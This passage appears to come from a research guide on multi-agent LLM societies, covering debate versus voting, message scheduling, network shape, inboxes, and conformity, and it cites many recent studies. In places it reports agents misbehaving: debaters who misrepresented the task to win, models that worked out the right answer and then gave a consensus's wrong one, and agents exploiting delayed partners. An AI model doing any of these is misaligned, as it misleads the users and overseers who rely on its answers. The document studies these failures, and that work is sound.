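It is unclear how much of the result depends on having opponents. Part of the harm from turn-taking came from mafia players who copied honest ones, which wouldn't happen in a society whose members all want the right answer. Huang and Xiao mention that in ChatEval, a 2024 system whose agents jointly evaluate texts, agents reached similar peak accuracy whether they spoke one by one or simultaneously. But cooperative agents can still fix on whatever the first speaker says. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate protocols, warns that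 early contributions can anchor later reasoning and increase conformity, while simultaneous writing preserves diversity.

Turn-taking does let agents answer each other's questions, as with the error code and the manual. Some of the protocols in the survey therefore alternate between simultaneous and sequential phases. A society that writes letters could sensibly have all agents send their observations and ask for what they lack at the same time, then answer each other in the following rounds.

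A program can keep letters independent even if it has to call the models one at a time. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to do this for two agents. The program shows each agent only the history up to the previous round, stores its message in a buffer, and reveals both messages only after both agents have finished writing. A builder who delivers each letter as soon as it is ready will unintentionally make the agents take turns, with the fastest agent going first.

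The number of rounds matters too, because a single broadcast round leaves no time for replies. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources, and without messages they blocked each other completely in 90% of runs. Three rounds of messages almost eliminated the problem, but one round did not. *DPBench* tests coordination, where agents need to know what the others are about to do, so it doesn't settle how many rounds a group needs to reach a true belief.

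Agents can also write at irregular times. In one experiment in *Physics of Agents* (2026), 32 agents act at random moments, on average once every two time steps. Each agent reads an inbox with the latest message from every neighbour, sends them its current answer, and then reconsiders. Keeping only the latest message is risky when agents hold private observations. If an agent reports an instrument reading in its first letter and only its conclusion in the second, a neighbour that checks its inbox only after the second letter arrives will never see the reading.

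Another option is to let agents decide when to write. *Time to Talk* (2025) describes an agent that played Mafia with people in a group chat, using a separate model call to decide repeatedly whether to send a message. In 21 games, it matched the human players in how often it wrote, when it wrote and how often it won. This is evidence of natural timing, but an agent that writes like a person may also share people's tendency to withhold private facts.

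### Whom to connect

If n agents all write to each other, they send n(n − 1) letters per round, or 2,450 for 50 agents. Limiting each agent to a few correspondents avoids most of these letters, but information then takes several rounds to cross the network. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) allows up to 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents. That makes 3 rounds if every agent writes to every other, 5 if the others correspond only with one central agent, and 99 for a chain of 50. In tests with 4 to 100 agents, only fully connected groups reached consensus consistently, even with this allowance.

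Other experiments found that the shape of the network mattered much less. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) placed 48 agents in each of 32 networks and asked them whether medical statements were correct, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". Half of the networks linked pairs at random. The others linked agents mainly to near neighbours, with some long-distance shortcuts. For ten rounds, each agent saw only its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and then answered again without being able to give reasons.

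Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus as the share of agents who gave the most common answer. When all agents ran on the same general model, Llama-3.1-8B, but had different roles such as "mathematician" or "chemist", consensus rose by only 0.03 to 0.04 over the discussion. When some ran on specialist versions of the model, trained on subjects such as medicine or cybersecurity, it rose by 0.17 to 0.19. Matching the roles to the specialists' subjects made no measurable difference, and the network changed the size of these effects slightly at most. Their earlier summary, from July 2026, covered 1,280 simulations and reported that specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus. The revised paper covers 2,560 simulations and reports a larger difference.

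The experiment shows that different models bring different beliefs into a group, while copies of one model with different job titles mostly don't. The larger shift doesn't show that specialists are especially persuasive. In 65% of the simulations with general models and different roles, all agents agreed from the start, so consensus couldn't rise. Groups with specialists started at a consensus of about 0.70 and still ended with less agreement than the others. Agents can also agree on a false medical statement, and consensus doesn't measure how often they did.

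The network may affect a group's speed of learning more than its final result. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents running gpt-oss-120b searched a grid for high payoffs and could see what their neighbours had found. With one version of the instructions, agents earned more in total when the network had short paths, but this advantage had disappeared by the final round. One sentence about where to start changed the payoff more than three times as much as the choice of network did.

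One thing that can change the final belief is how unequally agents influence it. Suppose the group's estimate is a weighted average of independent, equally accurate signals, and agent i's signal has the weight qᵢ. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of equally weighted signals that would be just as accurate:

N_eff = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

Five agents with a weight of 0.2 each count as five agents, but if one has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, they count as only 2.5. The paper proves that when agents attend to only a few others, the weight collapses onto a few of them. Wider attention spreads the weight out, but the result is optimal only if all agents have the same number of connections.

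Unequal influence can still help if the right agent has it. When Jain and colleagues combined models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in one network, more agents reached the truth if the stronger model had the most connections. A builder who knows which agent is most capable, or which has the best evidence, can give that agent the most connections. It is usually safer to give all agents the same number of correspondents. Letting agents choose their own correspondents is also risky. *Multi-Agent LLMs Fail to Explore Each Other* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents explore poorly when they interact with one another, and that their choices are often short-sighted and polarised.

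### Letters that wait in an inbox

The Mafia players who couldn't read everything received a random sample. It might be better to let each agent choose from an inbox. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, with up to 16,000 simulated agents, mostly running GPT-5.6-terra. Messages stay outside an agent's context until its own rules select them, and other rules determine what it remembers afterwards.

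In one test, an agent could read only some of 32 waiting messages and had to find a relevant one. When it could read four, the best method was to show the model one line about each message and let it choose. This worked 77% of the time, while every other method worked less than half the time. When the agent could read sixteen, it could find a relevant message every time by letting senders attach a refundable deposit and reading the messages with deposits first, which took much less computation. But a deposit shows only that the sender is willing to pay, and an attacker who offered twice the usual deposit kept all genuine requests from being read. In a cooperative society, an informative subject line such as "New reading from hall 2" would probably be more useful than a deposit.

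Forgetting a message can matter as much as skipping it. Sreedhar and colleagues had an agent organise 20 meetings at once and counted how often it proposed times that others had already rejected. With the complete correspondence, it did so about 11% of the time, but at 10.5 times the cost of reading only the relevant conversation. When its memory was limited and it dropped the oldest messages first, it repeated a rejected time 97% of the time. Keeping whole conversations reduced this to 80%, and letting the model choose what to keep, to 58%.

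Whole conversations were much less useful to an agent that had received many invitations, because its earlier promises were scattered across them. A short list of promises worked better. The observations relevant to an agent that gathers evidence may likewise come from many correspondents, so a running list of observations and their sources should be more useful to it than a few complete exchanges.

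Forwarding is unreliable when some agents don't read their mail. Sreedhar and colleagues simulated a network of 1,005 agents with heavy spam, in which half the agents gave priority to messages with deposits and the others read in order of arrival. Compared with when everyone used deposits, agents found 42% as many suitable partners through direct requests, but only 5% as many through requests that had to pass through other agents. An agent with an important observation should therefore write directly to those who need it.

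These tests of scheduling and finding partners measured whether a message arrived and got an answer, not whether a group came to believe the truth. The simulation also reused one model's answer for all agents that had received identical text, so those agents could not make independent errors.

In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for self-improving agents, messages are called letters. An address can name up to five parties, such as an agent, a person or a software repository, but exactly one of them has to handle the letter. The sender gets a receipt when the recipient has read the letter. By default, an agent can write to agents above and below it in a hierarchy, but not to its siblings. If two siblings hold complementary facts, a shared superior has to combine them or pass them on. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests how well agents manage private information, keeps messages confidential by giving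 each agent a separate view of the conversation that omits anything it wasn't sent.

Delays can change how agents behave as well as what they know. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had agents play a repeated game in which each could gain by exploiting the other. As the delay grew, agents began to exploit slow responses without being told to. With very long delays, cycles of exploitation became less frequent, and cooperation recovered. Agents that share a goal have no reason to exploit each other, but they could still reach a conclusion before a slow letter arrives.

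Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines private letters, delivery delays and a question with a right answer. The HiddenBench tasks would be easy to adapt for one. A program could hold each letter for a set number of rounds and then show it only to its addressee. The facts, the silent baseline and the full-information baseline would stay the same.

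## Choosing between discussion and a vote

A society has to end with one answer, which it can reach in three main ways. The agents can vote without writing to each other, they can discuss the question and then vote, or one agent can read all the evidence and decide alone. With five agents, a vote takes five calls to the model. A discussion with two rounds of letters takes fifteen, since every agent answers once at the start and again after each round, and the later calls are longer because they include the letters. A single reader needs only one call, though it may be long.

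A fair test would therefore compare this discussion with a vote of fifteen agents. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of fifteen is right 79% of the time. Adding voters helps less when they are copies of one model, because they share errors, but shared errors also limit a discussion among them.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

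*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two parts of multi-agent debate, the exchange of answers and the vote that follows. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The paper compares a vote on the first answers with nine versions of debate, which differed in who read whose answers and in the number of rounds. The table shows the average accuracy for two small, now old models.

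| Model | One agent | Vote of five | Best version of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the arithmetic questions, where the vote was right 99% of the time and this version of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both were right 73% of the time. With Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead on those six. So the results are better evidence that debate adds nothing to a vote than that debate does harm.

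The results of comparing debate with a vote also depend on how a program finds the final answer in an agent's text. On school mathematics, debate scored 75% and the vote 67% when an older method was used to find the answers. When the agents had to give their answers in a fixed format, debate rose to 89% and the vote to 94%. A builder who compares the two should first check how the answers are extracted.

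Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each agent has a weight α for every possible answer, and it gives the right answer, number 1, with probability

p = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

where K is the number of possible answers. After each round, the agent adds to each weight the number of agents, itself included, who gave that answer. Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that p is 0.6. On average, three of the five will answer correctly and two won't. The weights then become 6 and 4, and p is still 0.6. In a particular debate, four right answers would raise p to 0.7 and a single one would lower it to 0.4, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value.

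In this example, the first exchange lowers the accuracy of a vote from 68% to 67%. After it, all five agents have read the same answers, so their errors are more alike and cancel less often.

A vote without discussion improves with numbers, as Condorcet showed for questions with two answers. Choi and colleagues extend this to more answers. The right answer needs only to be the most probable one, even if each agent gives it less than half the time. If it leads the next most probable answer by Δ, and N agents vote, the vote is right with a probability of at least

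1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

provided that N is greater than K/Δ². With four possible answers and a lead of 20 percentage points, this guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 agents, so it says little about the groups of five in the experiments.

### Where the martingale argument stops

The proof requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read each other. It can fail in a chain or a ring, where agents read different answers, or when the agents run on different models. In a fully connected group of different models, the group's average belief can remain a martingale, but a strong agent's belief in the right answer may fall while the weak agents' beliefs rise.

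The measurements fit the theory fairly well. On most benchmarks the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round 1 to round 5, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40% with Qwen. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone scored 81%, but the agents' average was already down to 54% in round 1. Most of that drop seems to have come from the first exchange, after which accuracy stayed roughly flat.

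In the model, a wrong answer also has the same influence as a right one, whatever reasons come with it. To see how much this matters, the researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. In five-round debates where everyone read everyone, this raised average accuracy with Qwen from 71% to 83%, well above the vote. But it requires already knowing the answers. A practical substitute, letting agents keep an answer if it matches the majority's, raised accuracy to 75%, still slightly below the plain vote.

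For a society with private observations, the most important assumption is that letters contain only answers. Suppose two agents start at even odds, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. An agent that knows only its own signal gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 when the signal is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, which averages 0.58. If the agents report their signals to each other, the average rises to 0.64. An agent's belief in the true answer is then no longer a martingale, because each letter contains evidence that the reader didn't have.

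Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, state this condition for a judge who reads two debaters' letters. The judge's log-odds after reading are

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B

where Λ₀ comes from what the judge already knew. Each l compares how probable the letter is if the answer is yes with how probable it is if the answer is no. A letter that the judge would expect equally in both cases has an l of zero and can't help. Adding the terms also assumes that one letter doesn't merely repeat the other.

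Their experiments had pairs of different models look for mistakes in GPT-4's work. The models saw the same text but noticed different things, and a judge who always sided with the correct model would have avoided 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. Debaters who had to win scored 14 to 45 points below the better model alone in four of the six pairs, partly because they misrepresented the task and overstated their case. Debaters who had to agree scored slightly below the better model on average, and stronger agents often gave up correct judgements. Only a collaborative version scored above the better model on average. It asked debaters to supply missing points, look for faults in their own claims, and support them with quotations that a program checked against the text.

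Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration is at least as good as the alternatives, but the proof assumes that the debaters aim to inform the judge about the truth. Instructing debaters to do this doesn't guarantee that they will, so the experiments support collaboration better than the theorem does. The debaters in the main tests included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are no longer current.

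### Groups that moved towards the truth

*Physics of Agents* reports a more favourable result for discussion. Of its more than 10,000 groups, 6,400 answered mathematics questions with two possible answers. Each group had 32 agents running one of four small models, and each agent first saw the worked solution to a different problem, which served as its expertise. Over eight rounds, the agents sent their neighbours an answer with one reason for it. With all four models, more majorities switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

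The study adapts the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring magnetic particles align. An agent's answer is +1 or −1, and the probability that agent i next answers +1 is

P(sᵢ = +1) = σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the latest answer of neighbour j, wᵢⱼ is that neighbour's pull, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning on the question. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. The program labelled some neighbours as friendly and others as unfriendly, and the researchers estimated a separate pull for each kind. Friendly neighbours pulled strongly, while unfriendly ones pulled weakly or pushed the agent slightly away. These pulls favour agreement over a lasting split.

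The researchers then estimated the pull separately for neighbours who were right and neighbours who were wrong. The table shows the results for friendly neighbours. The last column gives the share of these neighbours that must be right for the two pulls to balance, if the agent has no leaning of its own.

| Model | Pull if right | Pull if wrong | Share needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 47% |
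| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 46% |

Neighbours who are right influence an agent only 11% to 17% more than neighbours who are wrong. A correct minority can therefore win if it is nearly half of the group, but a small one will usually lose. Correct answers may have more influence because they come with better reasons, which a reader can check in mathematics, but the model can't test this because it leaves out what the letters say. Some of the apparent influence could also come from agents that would have corrected themselves on a second attempt. Only a baseline with the same number of attempts and no letters could rule this out.

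The fitted model predicted agents' next answers on new mathematics questions with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 86%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 80% on a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the approach also works for much newer models. Predicting a whole discussion from the opening answers was harder, with scores of 61% to 69% for the four small models. Repeated runs with the same question, members and network often ended differently, so one discussion is a weak basis for a decision.

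Discussion also moved opinions on political statements, which have no right answer. With three of the four models, groups drifted towards the political right. A consistent shift after discussion isn't in itself a sign of learning, as the drift in discussions of Bitcoin also showed. In an early study, however, *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2024), agents playing Democrats and Republicans showed partisan biases like people's, but their beliefs became more accurate through deliberation. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them personas with little detail interfered with this improvement, while training on human data seemed to help.

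### Groups that started mostly wrong

In Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), agents answered multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers after seeing how many others had chosen each option and sometimes the others' average confidence, but no reasons or evidence. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Many of the groups that started mostly wrong confidently agreed on the wrong answer. Results on school science questions were similar, although confident errors were less common.

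In a model based on the behaviour of single agents, the tipping point was between 36% and 39% of agents starting with the right answer, which matched the experiments. It can be below half because wrong agents may be split among several answers. If 40% of agents choose the right answer and 30% choose each of two wrong ones, the right answer is already the most popular.

Hu points out that a change of mind is harmful exactly when the agent's first answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to recognise right answers. The study tested several signals for this, including the agent's stated confidence and the model's internal activity. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best signals ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and questions. In a simulation, a filter had to do this about 96% of the time to prevent the collapse.

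Hu also tried larger groups and groups of different models as remedies. Increasing the group from six agents to 24 made no difference. Mixed groups scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%, but a builder may not know in advance which member is best. A correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, although this figure rests on only about 5 to 21 questions per run. The agents could see how many others disagreed with them but couldn't exchange arguments, so the study doesn't show that a minority with decisive evidence would also lose if it could send that evidence. The study also used small models, and most groups came from a single model family.

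But reasons alone don't solve the problem. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, let groups of three agents read each other's explanations for two rounds and compared their votes before and after. The groups were ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all now old models.

| Questions | Combinations that got worse | Combinations that improved | Largest loss | Largest gain |
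|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 10 | 0 | 8.0 points | none |
| General knowledge | 7 | 3 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| School mathematics | 4 | 6 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

The largest loss was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 40% to 28%. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. For example, with two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Llama agent, accuracy on common sense fell by 0.8 points.

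### How far the first majority explains the difference

If discussion only made the first majority unanimous, a vote would give the same answer before and after it. Groups would become more confident without becoming more or less accurate, which is close to what Choi and colleagues found on most benchmarks. The first majority is more often wrong on hard questions, so a vote without discussion fails there too, but it shows how much the agents disagreed. A user who sees a three-to-two split can tell that the answer is uncertain, which they couldn't tell from a unanimous vote after discussion.

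Groups don't always end a discussion with the answer most of their agents gave at first. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, three Llama agents fell from 88% to 84% on school mathematics, while three Mistral agents rose from 44% to 46%. These are averages, so each group could have been mostly right on some questions and mostly wrong on others. But if a group had always followed its first majority, its score wouldn't have changed.

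Letters can therefore also affect the result, either because readers check the reasons in them or because bad reasons lead readers to abandon right answers. Mathematics should favour checking, and it did in *Physics of Agents*, yet the Qwen agents did much worse at arithmetic after reading each other's answers. The instructions may be partly responsible. Choi's and Wynn's prompts both told agents to treat the others' answers as additional advice and asked for a revised or updated answer, which could encourage needless changes. None of these studies varied the difficulty, the first majority and the content of the letters separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

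The studies also disagree mostly about agents without private observations. In a hidden profile, a vote among agents that haven't communicated fails even if every agent reasons perfectly, and adding more such agents only makes the wrong majority larger.

### When one agent should read everything

Exchanging letters still works much less well than having all the evidence in one place. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents, each given different facts, chose between two options, such as two investments. Groups running Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, while single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. The gap that HiddenBench found with older models has narrowed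 for the strongest model in this test but hasn't closed.

A single reader can still overlook or misinterpret something. A builder can reduce random errors by giving the complete evidence to several readers, preferably on different models, and letting them vote without discussion. This combines the full-information baseline with a vote, and each reader still needs only one call.

Some tasks don't need a single conclusion. Anthropic had agents search for security flaws in software, either coordinating through a shared forum or working independently. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent ones about 310,000. But the independent agents had instructions to focus on certain directories, and within those directories both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the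 independent agents found. When a program or a person can check each item that agents find, it can make sense to run both methods and keep everything that passes.

### A rule for choosing

For a task that needs one conclusion, a builder can go through these cases in order:

1. If all the observations can go to one agent and fit comfortably into its context, give them to one reader. If the decision is important, use several separate readers and take a vote.
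2. If the observations are too long or too confidential to collect in one place, let the agents write to each other. They should send observations with their sources before they recommend an answer, ask for what they lack, and then vote without seeing each other's votes.
3. If all the agents already have the same evidence, let them vote without discussion. If the vote is close, look for new evidence, for example by running a calculation or taking another measurement, before paying for another round of letters.

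In the second case, confidential material needs some care, because a letter can reveal as much as the original document. Reporting only conclusions or probabilities is safer, but it fails when the facts are informative only in combination.

The third case depends on the assumption that the most popular answer among independent agents is right. A builder can test this on past problems with known answers, recording the group's vote before and after discussion. Suppose that, across 100 problems, discussion corrects the vote on 12 and spoils it on 4. Discussion then gives a net gain of eight correct answers, and it is worth using if a larger vote with the same compute gains fewer.

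## Recognising conformity and groupthink

A builder can use past problems to check whether discussion usually helps, but on a new problem a user can see only that the agents agree. They may agree because their combined evidence is strong, or because they have followed one another. Knowing how strongly the agents follow a majority that has no evidence helps the user tell which.

### Agreement where there is nothing to know

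De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; revised version published in *Science Advances*, August 2026), using ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They gave groups of up to 1,000 agents a choice between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z", with half starting on each side. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own earlier choice. They got no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

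Let m be the share of agents who support the first opinion minus the share who support the second, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly agents follow the larger side. With β = 0.5, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the larger side with probability 0.55, so the lead shrinks and eventually disappears. With β = 1.5, the probability is 0.65 and the lead grows. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1. The same formula describes the Curie–Weiss model, a version of the Ising model in which all particles influence each other equally.

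A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not always a unanimous one. At β = 1.5, the group settles at about 93 to 7. Even when nearly everyone agrees, each agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Unanimity becomes likely once this number falls below one, which requires

β > ½ ln N

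The threshold for the majority force is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, although the models counted items in long lists about as well as in short ones. Each model therefore has a critical group size, beyond which full agreement would take impractically long. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold with 1,000 agents. These models all date from 2023 and 2024.

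Following the list was sensible, since it was the only information the agents had and the two options were equally good. But the result shows that hundreds of agents can become unanimous just from seeing each other's choices, so unanimity alone is not evidence of knowledge.

### When the agents lean one way

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with opinions that mean something, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They tested 100 pairs of opinions on nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are newer than the first ten but no longer current, and the researchers switched off their reasoning or kept it to a minimum. The same curve fitted almost all the results once it included a bias h towards one of the opinions:

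P = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

A strong enough majority can override the bias. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent chooses the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. When 90% of the others hold the opposite opinion, it chooses the one it leans towards only 8% of the time. The group then settles with about 94% holding the opposite opinion, although it would have settled on the one it leans towards if it had started evenly split. At β = 2, this can happen with any bias smaller than 0.27. With a larger bias, the group always returns to the opinion it leans towards.

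Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always ended with a majority for the first. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly all groups kept it. Groups ended up favouring "renewable energy" whatever the starting split. Based on the fitted curves, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group running Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In a check with 20 pairs per model, the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed trapped from those that recovered.

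A temporary influence can also have a permanent effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 that could. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the 35 had left. For some pairs of opinions, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a minority that posts more often than the others can have the influence of a larger one. In a society that exchanges letters, a program should therefore count how many authors hold a view rather than how many letters express it.

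The paper concludes that testing models one at a time can't guarantee the safety of a group. The experiments support this warning, but they probably exaggerate how readily agents conform. The agents couldn't give reasons, decline to answer or see their own previous opinion, and an agent that remembers its opinion would be less likely to change it.

The paper also reports that more advanced models follow majorities more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less swayed by the popularity of songs. The tasks may explain the difference. Hashemi's agents could read the lyrics, while the models in this paper had little to read besides the list of opinions.

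### How group size changes a bias

Agents can also develop a common preference that none of them had at the start. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five encounters but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

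Testing agents without memories can't reveal biases that come from how they respond to past encounters. Agents running Llama 3.1 70B, choosing between "Q" and "M", had no measurable preference in their first encounter, when they chose "M" 51% of the time. By their third, they chose it 56% of the time, because they responded asymmetrically to their memories. An agent that had played "M" against "Q" and then "Q" against "M" chose "M" next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose "Q" only 45% of the time. Each match on "M" then made further matches on "M" more likely.

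Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the effect depends on the number of agents. They measured how four models respond to every possible memory, then simulated large groups from these measurements and checked the simulations against groups of real agents. The options were eleven pairs of words. Interaction had three kinds of effect:

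- It amplified a preference that single agents already had.
- It created a preference where single agents had none. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 every time.
- It reversed a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

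The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field equation, which describes the group by the share xₖ of agents that have each possible memory k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents that lose memory k because a new encounter replaces part of it. The second counts agents that acquire it, where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. In a very large group, chance averages out and the equation determines the outcome. Agreement on either word may be stable, but a group that starts with empty memories always moves towards the same word. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can lead to agreement on the other word.

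Repeating a discussion to check its result may not reveal a shared bias when the group is large. If 1,000 agents reach the same answer in ten out of ten runs, the evidence may be strong, or the agents may share a bias that leads them to that answer every time. Small groups with the same bias would reach different answers from one run to the next.

The naming game rewards agents for matching, which a society meant to find the truth shouldn't do. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, which is closer to an exchange of letters. Larger groups again developed stronger biases, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

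### Giving way to a wrong majority

The tasks in these experiments had no right answer. In another study by De Marzo's group, models compared the lengths of lines in pictures, as Asch's subjects had done. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that the models were always right when alone but often gave the wrong answer after reading that other participants had chosen it. The effect depended on the size and unanimity of the group. Models also conformed more when the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when they were "kids" or "chatbots".

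In 2026, Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li of the University of Waterloo looked for cases in which a model works out the right answer and then gives a different one. AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* describes their experiment. A model had to find an identification number by following a chain of three facts hidden among irrelevant log entries. The prompt also suggested a wrong number, and most versions added that two or more named models had already agreed on it and would review the answer.

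In one set of tasks, GPT-5.4 was right every time without reviewers. With two reviewers, it was right 23% of the time and gave the reviewers' number 74% of the time. A second model graded GPT-5.4's written reasoning from 1 to 5 for its use of the three facts, and the average was about 3.4. Shehata and Li conclude that the model often knew the right answer and suppressed it. The grades are only indirect evidence, because a text can mention all three facts without drawing the right conclusion. A stronger test would count the cases in which the reasoning contains the right number but the answer gives the wrong one.

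Some drops in accuracy had causes other than conformity. In another set of tasks, a single reviewer lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 10%, but the model gave the reviewer's number in only 7% of cases. In 85% it didn't engage with the problem at all. Measured by accuracy alone, this would have looked like an extreme case of conformity. A builder should therefore record which wrong answer an agent gives as well as how often it is wrong.

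The reviewers existed only as names in the prompt, so the experiment shows how a model responds to a reported consensus, not what happens in a live discussion. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed accurate in two of the three sets of tasks, but in the third it was right only about half the time, with or without reviewers.

### Private answers and public ones

Someone who gives in to a group may still privately disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues looked for this in live discussions by asking every agent for two answers per round, one for the group and one that nobody else would see (*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, 2026).

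In the main task, five agents choose between two job candidates, and the right choice is the one with more positive findings. All five know three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also have one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so they see the weaker one ahead by four to three. Up to three informed agents have four private findings for the stronger candidate instead of two, so they start with the right answer. In each of three rounds, every agent recommends a candidate and may reveal one of its private findings.

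The program asks for the private answer in a separate call, with the same evidence and the same letters from other agents, because an agent that gives its public and private answers in one reply tends to keep them consistent. With these extra calls, a discussion among five agents takes 35 calls instead of 20.

The analysis uses three rates:

- The withholding rate c is how often an agent publicly supports the majority when its previous private answer was different.
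- The internalisation rate a is how often such an agent's private answer has moved to the majority as well.
- The net correction rate γ is how often agents that face disagreement change from wrong to right, minus how often they change from right to wrong.

Now suppose a few agents hold the right answer in a group that is mostly wrong. In each round, a share c × a of them adopts the wrong answer. The others speak up, and each wins over γ agents on average. The number of agents with the right answer is therefore multiplied in each round by

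Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

It grows if c is below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, c* is 0.6. A group that withholds half of its disagreement then has a Λ of 1.05, so it recovers. If a is 0.6 instead, c* falls to 0.33 and the same group has a Λ of 0.85, so it loses the right answer.

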